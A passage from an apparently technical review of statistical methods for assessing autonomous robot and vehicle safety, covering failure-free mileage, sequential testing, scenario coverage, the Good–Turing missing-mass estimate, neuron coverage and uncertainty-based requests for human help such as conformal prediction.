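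In the first-day calculation, the worst case puts the remaining doubt at about one injury in 27,000 trips. A robot with that rate would probably have completed its 3,000 trips without an injury, but a fleet of them would injure three or four people on the first day. Using the earlier worst case, with the doubt just above the target, would have given a 93% chance of a first day without injuries. Zhao and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it always makes the result too optimistic.

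In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues use partial priors to assess a robot while it is working. Their example is an underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore structures. They compute a range for the failure rate, rather than a single number, from a few prior bounds and the time that has passed without a catastrophic failure. They then use that range in a model of the mission to get the highest and lowest plausible chances of success.

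### After a failure

A single death greatly increases the mileage that the conservative method requires. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death would take 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior, but 3.88 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. By the same theorem, one death would raise the mileage needed to match human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion.

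The increase is so large because the death changes the worst-case prior, which now puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessors consider physically possible instead of at the engineering goal. Zhao and colleagues set that lowest rate at one death in a million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the doubters were right. If a company calls the death bad luck and asks to continue testing, a regulator can use the calculation to decide how many more clean miles to demand. For a car that already has an extremely long clean record, the number levels off at 1/ε, or about 9 billion miles.

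The company might also point out that its safety drivers take over less and less often. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted *software reliability growth models*, which extrapolate the trend in a program's failures, to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data. They found the forecasts useful for planning further tests but rejected them as evidence of safety. One reason is that takeovers depend on the driver. Another is that a falling trend describes the average effect of past updates. The latest update, which will be running when passengers ride, may have made the car worse, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

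Fixing even hundreds of faults may not make a system much safer either, because each fault may cause failures very rarely. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Adams of large IBM programs, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average.

The log must also record what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. If the log counts errors without separating these two kinds, an assessor has to guess how many there were of each, and Salako and Muhammad show that even guesses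 meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In the hospital's log, an entry that reads "stopping error" could mean a late delivery or a near miss with a patient.

### Restarting the count

The 95% in the zero-failure formula applies to one test of a length fixed in advance. If the robot injures someone after 200,000 trips, the maker might change the software and start counting again from zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as the normal procedure after a serious failure. Restarting the count limits the chance of error in each attempt, but not over all attempts together.

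If the changes do nothing, a robot slightly worse than the target has about a 5% chance of passing each time. It will eventually pass, on average at the 20th attempt, after 1.9 million trips and 19 injuries. The final report would show 300,000 clean trips, although the complete record would show one injury per 100,000 trips. A shorter test makes the problem much worse. If the test required only 3,000 clean trips, a robot ten times worse than the target would have a 98% chance of passing within three attempts.

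Restarting is fair if the change removed the fault, since the old injuries are then weak evidence about the new version. But a failure-free run alone cannot show that the fault is gone. The maker needs separate evidence, such as a test that recreates the situation that led to the injury and shows that the new software handles it.

Extending a test instead of restarting it also raises the risk of error. A hospital could plan a test of 474,000 trips that allows one injury, or one of 630,000 trips that allows two. Each has the same 5% risk of error as 300,000 trips with none, if the hospital chooses its test beforehand. If it starts with the shortest test and extends to the next whenever the robot fails the current one, a robot exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing by the second test and a 9.4% chance of passing by the third. If the hospital keeps extending the test, that robot is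 certain to pass eventually.

Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester names two failure rates, an unacceptable one, p₀, and a good one, p₁. After n trips and k injuries, the evidence in favour of the good rate is approximately

ratio = (p₁/p₀)^k × e^((p₀ − p₁)n).

Each clean trip raises the ratio slightly, and each injury lowers it sharply. If the tester allows a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test ends in acceptance when the ratio reaches 19, ends in rejection when it falls to 1/19, and continues while it is between the two.

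For the hospital robot, let p₀ be the target limit and p₁ a rate ten times lower. The robot passes after 327,000 trips without an injury, and each injury adds 256,000 trips to that requirement. A second injury within the first 185,000 trips fails it. The hospital can check the results after every trip, and a robot whose injury rate is at or above the limit still has only about a 5% chance of ever passing.

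The shortest possible test is slightly longer than the fixed test's 300,000 trips. The main benefit, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, is that a tester can continue after a failure without starting again. The length depends heavily on p₁. If the hospital wanted the test to recognise a robot only 20% better than the limit, even a test with no failures would take 1.5 million trips. Both rates must be at least as strict as the requirement. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems because it set the second rate looser than the requirement, which shortened the test but lost the guarantee against passing an unsafe system.

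*Confidence sequences*, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, do not require choosing a single p₁. They give a new limit on the failure rate after every trip, with at least a 95% probability that all the limits are correct, however long the test lasts. One way to build them is to average Wald's ratio over many possible values of p₁. If the robot's true failure rate is p₀, this average starts at 1 and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. The hospital can therefore rule out any rate for which the average has reached 20.

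If the average gives most weight to rates around one in a million, the robot would need about 328,000 trips without an injury to meet its target, or 627,000 if one injury occurs. If the average gives equal weight to every possible rate, the robot would need about 1.7 million trips without an injury. The hospital has to choose the weights before the test begins, but it can then check the results every day and stop whenever it likes. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same during the test, so it does not cover a robot whose software changes halfway.

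### Failure rates that differ between situations

A single failure rate can hide large differences between situations. Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the overall rate as the sum of the failure rates for each kind of situation, each weighted by that situation's share of use. A robot can therefore meet the target on average and still be dangerous in rare situations.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate these rates separately. They tested a neural network that detects people, cars and other objects in traffic photographs. Over all conditions it found 65% of 24,650 people, and the large sample made this estimate look very precise. On clear days it also found 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, from which they estimate a detection rate of 25%, with wide uncertainty. When they combined the separate estimates, the overall average stayed at 65%, but their measure of uncertainty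 was 21 times larger than when they pooled all the examples.

With little data, the prior affects the estimate again. The data set contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. Herd and colleagues' method estimates a 33% detection rate there, mostly because the prior was 50%, and marks the estimate as highly uncertain. The system also has to recognise which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the network's performance in fog looked better than it was.

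Evidence from one situation can count towards another, though usually for less. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer, even though the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

The hospital robot's 3,000 clean trips put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its average injury rate. If 30 of those trips crossed wet floors, the upper bound for wet floors, based on those trips alone, is only about 1 in 10. Dividing the 30 trips further, by day and night or by whether there was a crowd, would leave some groups with no trips.

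## Enough kinds of situation: coverage measures

The robot's 30 trips over wet floors are its only evidence about wet floors, and another 3,000 trips along a dry corridor would add almost nothing to that evidence. A car that has driven a million miles on one empty road may never have met a cyclist. Software testers therefore count kinds of situation as well as trips or miles. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that testing has included.

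Choosing situations deliberately can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the robot fails whenever a lift opens onto a darkened corridor, which happens on one trip in 10,000. In 3,000 ordinary trips, the hospital has only a 26% chance of encountering that situation. A tester can find the fault in one trip by setting up the situation, but only if they think of darkened corridors.

### Scenario catalogues

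The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a *scenario* as a series of scenes over time, shaped by actions and events such as a traffic light turning green. Engineers group scenarios into types, such as the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar starts with a finite list of these types, called abstract scenarios, and turns them into concrete tests by filling in their parameters. For a cut-in, these could be the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds.

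Engineers build the list by dividing the operating domain into factors. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) uses a common six-layer scheme that runs from the road through other road users to weather and digital information. For a hospital, the factors might include floor surface, lighting, crowding and type of obstacle.

Ten factors with four values each give about a million combinations, so the robot's 3,000 trips would have covered less than 0.3% of them even if every trip had been different. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as a wet floor with dim light. There are only 720 pairs, and each trip covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trips can cover them all. This works if one or two factors are enough to trigger most faults, but it could still miss a fault that needs a wet floor, dim light and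 a child running.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether anyone has identified them. The hospital's version might look like this:

| | Robot behaves safely | Robot behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Empty, dry corridor | Wet floor, on which the robot brakes too late |
| Unknown | Balloons drifting past | Trailing drip line that the sensors miss |

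The hospital can only fill in the bottom row with hindsight, because listing a situation makes it known.

According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires a manufacturer to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly and change the system where that risk is too high. The manufacturer must also show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. The standard's diagram of the four areas shows numbers of scenarios rather than risk, and one common hazard can pose more risk than a hundred rare ones.

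According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of scenario generation methods, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. But it doesn't provide a way to measure how many hazardous scenarios remain or how often they occur.

### Estimating what testing has missed

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question in its title as a version of the *coupon collector's problem*. Someone who buys football stickers at random can calculate how many they will probably need to buy to complete the album, and the answer depends largely on the rarest sticker.

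Test engineers don't know how many types of driving scenario exist. To check whether recorded driving has missed any, Hauer and colleagues count how often each known type occurs, add a hypothetical type with a chosen probability, and scale down the other probabilities to make room for it. They then simulate random draws to find how many are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once. If the recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, they conclude that no type at least as common as the hypothetical one is missing.

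For an imaginary type with a probability of one in 1,000, the calculation gave about 3,000 scenarios in three of the four example distributions. For one in 100,000, it gave between 299,000 and 334,000 in all four. Lists of 15 and 45 known types gave nearly the same results. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure formula, with "no new type" in place of "no injury". The hospital robot's 3,000 trips had a 95% chance of including any given kind of situation that occurs once in 1,000 trips, but only a 3% chance of including one that occurs once in 100,000.

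The method accounts for a single missing kind of situation, but many may be missing at once. If 100 unknown kinds each occurred once in 100,000 trips, the fleet would meet about 100 such situations a day. The relevant measure is then the *missing mass*, the probability that the next situation is of a kind never met before.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass while working on the German navy's Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If you remove one trip from the log and its kind appears nowhere else, that trip would have been a new kind to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such trips in the log therefore estimates the chance that the next trip will be a new kind.

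Suppose the robot met six kinds of situation exactly once each in its 3,000 trips. The estimate is then that about 0.2% of future trips (6/3,000) will bring a kind of situation that the test never included. That is 200 times the injury target, or about 200 trips a day for the fleet. New situations are not necessarily dangerous, but to meet its target the robot would have to get through at least 199 of every 200 unfamiliar ones without an injury, even if it never injured anyone in a familiar situation.

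The estimate is nearly unbiased, but a single log can be misleading. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ K₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n),

where K₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n the number of observations. For the robot at 95% confidence, the second term is about 16.8%, and the limit on the missing mass is 17%. To shrink that term to 0.2%, the size of the estimate itself, would take about 21 million trips.

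The limit is so loose partly because it holds for any number of kinds in any proportions. For many mixes of situations, the true value will be much closer to 0.2%. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reviews results showing that no estimator reliably gets the ratio right for every mix, even with unlimited data. A hospital needs that ratio, because one surprise in 500 trips and one in 50,000 call for very different decisions.

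### Coverage inside the model

Programmers have long measured *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because a line that never runs could contain any mistake. A neural network runs the same lines for nearly every input, so a few tests cover them all. Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron here is a unit of the network that outputs a number, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a threshold, such as 0.25:

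neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold in at least one test / all neurons.

If one test activates 300 of 1,000 neurons and another activates 100 more, coverage is 40%. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Pei and colleagues also used the measure to search for inputs on which similar networks disagreed.

Later coverage measures are finer-grained. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DeepGauge, which divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections. It then checks how many sections the tests reach and whether any test pushes a neuron's output outside that range.

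Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption that higher coverage makes a better test. They added a term rewarding the activation of more neurons to algorithms that alter inputs to make a network fail. The resulting tests found fewer defects and used less natural-looking inputs, and the network's outputs leaned more heavily towards some answers.

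Other studies have found similar results. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not rise with it. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of systems that learn by trial and error. Two networks played Mountain Car, a simple control game, and high coverage did not correspond to high reward.

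*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers one explanation for the early successes. Tests with high coverage often came from programs that were searching for failures, and the faults were probably found because of the search rather than the coverage. Neurons also differ from lines of code because a network usually spreads one task over many neurons. The hospital robot could activate the same neurons whether it stops for a patient in time or too late.

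No single measure has taken neuron coverage's place. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework for judging test sets, still includes it but adds several alternatives:

- *Surprise adequacy* measures how far a test's pattern of neuron activity is from the patterns in training.
- *Input distribution coverage* uses a second network to compress inputs into a few features, then checks which combinations of features the tests include.
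- *Boundary coverage* looks at how well tests explore the borders between the model's possible decisions.
- A *mutation score* is the share of deliberately damaged versions of a system that the tests expose.

The mutation score addresses the main weakness of neuron coverage, because it measures whether tests detect faults. If testers damaged the robot's obstacle detector in 100 ways and their tests caught 60, the score would be 60%. The score is informative only if the artificial damage resembles the faults that real training produces.

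Researchers have also kept developing measures of activity inside the network. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some criteria that track how the neurons in a layer vary together and others that follow the chains of neurons that matter most to a decision. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the layer-based criteria. The computation required is another obstacle for large models. For one criterion in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), it grows roughly with the square of the number of tests.

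### A driving test for driverless cars

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a safety assessment that an outside organisation can run without access to a car's software. They explain the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and give results in *Part II*. One half, the *Behavioral Competency Test*, resembles a human driving test and checks how the car handles a list of known scenarios. The other, the *Driving Intelligence Test*, puts the car in continuous simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate and find problems outside that list.

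The competency test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in, turning right and stopping for a traffic light. The crash types these skills represent made up 63.3% of reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible tests by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They left out trivial and unavoidable cases and sampled the dangerous ones most densely, which produced 36 tests. The car attempts each test three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

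They applied the assessment to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Test cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% |
| Another car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Oncoming car in the lane | 51 | 71% |
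| Other car turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |

A catalogue with one entry for "pedestrian crosses the road" could have hidden the difference between the first two rows. Avoiding a collision also did not always mean driving well. The software passed the cut-in test but overreacted in 81% of cases, and unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash.

In about 3,500 simulated laps, the Driving Intelligence Test estimated that Autoware.Universe has 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulation makes dangerous manoeuvres more common than in real traffic, then corrects the estimate for this. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware.Universe may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the test didn't measure how well it detects them.

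The laps also exposed a software fault at a small roundabout. When another car edged in at a particular position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. A list of standard roundabout tests could easily have missed the fault because it occurred only with a specific arrangement of cars. Autoware's developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

That fault also illustrates a weak point in the competency test. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one test would also pass similar tests, and they treat a narrower range of situations as similar when the risk is higher. Their confidence calculation sets the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero, so it could miss a fault that appears only at one relative position between two tests the car passed.

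Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real cars. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten tests, five with a dummy vehicle turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing outside a crosswalk. They describe these trials as a demonstration rather than a comprehensive assessment. Even if the ten tests had been a random sample, the results would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A Lincoln fitted with Autoware.Universe drove on the physical track among virtual cars and had several kinds of crash, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light.

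### Who draws up the categories

Every coverage figure depends on how someone has sorted situations into kinds. If the hospital labels all 3,000 trips "delivery", no kind appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If it records the exact position of every bystander, each trip is unique, and the estimate for the same trips is 100%. Finer categories are also individually rarer, so it takes longer to see them all.

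Sorting scenarios into predefined categories can hide new situations. One of Hauer and colleagues' example distributions came from real driving data that other researchers had sorted by hand into six predefined types. Since every scenario had to go into one of the six, more data could not have revealed a seventh. Software can group scenarios automatically, as *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does for motorways. But the number of groups then depends on how the software measures similarity, and Hauer and colleagues warn that certification authorities may find the groups hard to interpret.

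A catalogue can score well on coverage and still leave out something important. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore distinguishes coverage from *completeness*, which means that the data contain all the relevant details of the operating domain and the scenarios capture all the relevant details in the data. A hospital's catalogue could cover every combination of floor, lighting and crowding without recording whether a drip line was trailing from a bed. More data from the same places may not help. Hauer and colleagues point out that driving further in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

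A more basic objection is that a system can face a situation without handling it correctly. Autoware.Universe faced all 14 kinds of situation in the competency test, so its coverage of that list was 100%, yet it failed eight of them. Coverage therefore has to be reported with a pass rate for each kind, and estimating those rates when failures are rare again requires the large numbers of trips that reliability engineers call for. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test that concentrated on unusual situations could miss most of the crashes.

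The tests may also have to change when the system does. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a recorded traffic scenario with a gap between two cars. One version of a driving system moves into the gap without leaving enough room. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the recording no longer tests its lane changes. A hospital that reuses its old scenarios after each software update could report the same coverage while testing less.

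*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared existing test methods and found that many fall short on effectiveness or validity. Companies still use scenario catalogues, but *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that determining whether the evidence is comprehensive enough remains a problem.

Defenders of catalogues reply that a list doesn't have to be complete at first, because it grows with use. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan before release how they will monitor vehicles on the road, and to reconsider the risk when new hazards emerge. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a way to model how often different scenarios occur, using data from ordinary Mercedes-Benz cars. When one car encounters an unusual situation, engineers can add it to the tests for every later version.

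The hospital fleet could extend its catalogue quickly. In three days it would make 300,000 trips, enough for a 95% chance of encountering any given kind of situation that occurs once in 100,000 trips. But no supervisor would be present when the fleet first encountered each new kind, and the fleet might encounter it in several buildings before anyone had updated the software.

The catalogue also grows only if someone notices that a situation was new. If a robot narrowly misses a trailing drip line and delivers its linen on time, the log may show an ordinary delivery.

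## Letting the system ask for help: uncertainty estimates

If the robot could recognise a trailing drip line as unfamiliar, it could stop and call a nurse, and the call would record the new situation. Many robotics researchers therefore argue that autonomy doesn't have to be granted in a single, final decision. The robot acts alone where it is reliable, calls a person where it is not, and calls less often as it learns. It decides before each action whether it can act alone, unlike Trinh and colleagues' robot, which decided once that it had seen enough demonstrations.

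The system decides whether to ask for help using an *uncertainty estimate*, a number it produces for how likely its output is to be wrong. In *selective prediction*, the system acts only when this number is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Lowering the threshold reduces errors but makes the system ask for help more often.

Suppose that without help the robot would injure someone once in 10,000 trips, ten times the target rate. It could meet the target by calling for help on 5% of trips, if those included 90% of the trips that would have ended in an injury and the helpers prevented all those injuries. The fleet would then make 5,000 calls a day. If the uncertainty estimate were no better than chance, the robot would have to call on 90% of trips to prevent as many injuries.

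A robot's average success rate doesn't show how well it identifies dangerous trips. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests models that predict a person's next action from the start of a movement, and argues that accuracy alone cannot show whether the models are ready to work with people. It therefore also measures selective prediction and *calibration*, which is whether predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time.

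### Answering only when the answer is certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this idea. The learner receives inputs one at a time and must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know". After replying "I don't know", it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit.

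A PAC learner gets all its examples at the start from a fixed distribution, and may then be wrong at a rate of ε. A "knows what it knows" learner must handle inputs in any order, even one an adversary chooses. This requirement suits a robot, because its actions affect which situations it meets next.

The simplest such learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining rules give the same answer for a new input, it gives that answer. Otherwise it asks, and the reply eliminates at least one rule. A learner that starts with |H| rules therefore asks at most |H| − 1 times. In an example from Li and colleagues, one of a bar's regulars starts fights and another always prevents them. The owner doesn't know which two they are, but wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the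 owner needs at most 379 observations, even though the regulars can form over a million groups.

For the hospital robot's 2^20 possible controllers, the limit is 1,048,575 requests, though one lucky request could eliminate half the controllers. Some kinds of rule take many requests to learn without errors. Suppose a corridor is safe only if certain conditions hold, such as a dry floor and a working light, and the robot has to learn which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that answers "unsafe" whenever it is in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes, all needless stops. A learner that is not allowed any mistakes can need on the order of a million requests, so a hospital would probably prefer the needless stops.

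The guarantee also requires the true rule to be on the list. If none of the rules accounts for drip lines, they can all classify the corridor as clear, and the robot will drive on without asking for help.

### Handing back control

Nobody can list every neural network that fits the robot's data, so engineers train an *ensemble* of perhaps five networks that start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. The networks tend to give similar outputs where the data are plentiful, but their outputs can diverge elsewhere. The robot calls for help when the spread exceeds a threshold.

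SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017) uses a separate model to predict how wrong the robot's next action will be, and hands control to an expert when the predicted error is above a threshold. It builds on DAgger, a training method in which an expert labels the situations that the robot's own actions lead to, so that the robot also learns to recover from its mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes two successors to SafeDAgger. Menda and colleagues also hand over control when the models in an ensemble disagree, and found that this made their robot more robust. Hoque and colleagues let the expert keep control until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, so the expert does more work in total but is interrupted less often.

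A robot can be uncertain about which action to take even when all the options are safe. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup. Five networks could choose five different good grasps, and the robot would call a nurse when it didn't need help.

A system can also stop asking too soon. It learns the right answer only when it asks, so if it overestimates its accuracy early on, it may never correct the estimate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on language models that pass questions to busy experts, ran one such learner 100 times on mathematics problems. The learner used its average accuracy so far to decide whether to defer. Across the runs, it deferred on 15% to 31% of problems, and its total regret over all the problems ranged from 11 to 10,658. Regret was higher in runs where it deferred less. A learner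 that used a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy did not have this problem.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose a bed blocks the corridor, and the robot's model gives 70% confidence to waiting, 25% to passing on the left and 5% to turning back. These percentages may be badly wrong. *Conformal prediction* turns them into a rule with a guarantee, using N *calibration cases* for which someone has recorded the right choice:

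1. Give each calibration case a score, equal to one minus the confidence that the model gave to the right choice.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated error rate. Call this score q.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

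With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps the options with at least 20% confidence, so it asks whether to wait or pass on the left.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that its score is no higher than the 90th score, in which case the right choice is among the options kept. This holds however poor the model's percentages are, but a worse model keeps more options and asks for help more often.

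Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that take instructions in everyday language. Someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then applies the procedure above to the model's confidence in each option. When a task has several steps, the whole sequence counts as one calibration case, which avoids treating the steps as independent. The case is scored by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right choice.

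Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold. They adjusted this threshold so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success.

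| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with less help than Simple Set, but a person still had to help on most trials. The kitchen robot also failed to complete some tasks even though its plan was correct. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes an accurate description of the scene, a robot that can carry out the chosen plan, and a person who answers correctly. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of trials that needed help rose to 86%.

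Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples several possible motions, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then picks the one that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". After conformal calibration, the robot acts if one motion remains and asks what the user wants if there are several. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration.

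*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, November 2026) calibrates the threshold for asking for help on whole tasks. Its system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the robot's next action is from an expert's. Developers run the robot with each of K candidate thresholds on the same calibration tasks, with an expert available, and count the failed tasks. They keep a threshold only if, with a true failure rate at the limit, the probability of so few failures would be at most δ/K. Of the thresholds they keep, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. On four sets of simulated tasks and with three robot models, average success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than for a similar system that never asks. R2-VLA met its target in most but not all settings.

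This comes closer to what a hospital wants, because it counts harm rather than wrong choices. But with 20 candidate thresholds and the hospital's target, each threshold would need about 600,000 trips without an injury, the same number a maker needs when it tests 20 versions on the same trips. Changing the threshold changes where the robot goes, so the thresholds can't share trips, and testing all 20 would take 12 million.

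Some researchers doubt that conformal prediction suits robots that act over many steps. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses it only as a diagnostic baseline. Its own method tracks the uncertainty of a robot model's outputs over time and learns when to call for help. This method worked most reliably when people had labelled the training data in detail.

### A mentor who is needed less and less

None of these results shows that requests for help will eventually become rare. Separate theoretical work is about whether an agent can become self-sufficient when some mistakes are permanent. Trial and error alone cannot work in that case, because any untried action might be disastrous, but a mentor can show the agent what to do without it having to try the alternatives.

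*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It considers the most probable models that together cover a share β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value among them. It tends to defer to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

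They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to cause any given kind of event for the first time, although the mentor still might. Suppose no robot has ever run over a drip line. One of the robot's models matches the real world exactly until that happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The robot's experience can't rule this model out, so a pessimistic enough robot avoids drip lines or defers to the mentor, even if nobody has told it that drip lines matter.

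The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models of the world, that the mentor's behaviour is among its models of the mentor, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The models must also be able to compute whether the event has happened. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent will take to match its mentor, and their agent needs far too much computation to be built unless its models are very simple.

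Cohen, Hutter and Nanda removed the rewards and had the agent imitate its mentor. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives the mentor a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of continuing, while another gives 60% and 40%. The agent then stops with a probability of 60%, continues with 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%. It asks for help less often as the models converge.

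The results assume that the true mentor is among the models, and that the designer sets the cut-off for plausible models, α, well below the prior probability w of the true one. The true model then stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero, and any event that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This last result also assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whether the mentor or the imitator chose it.

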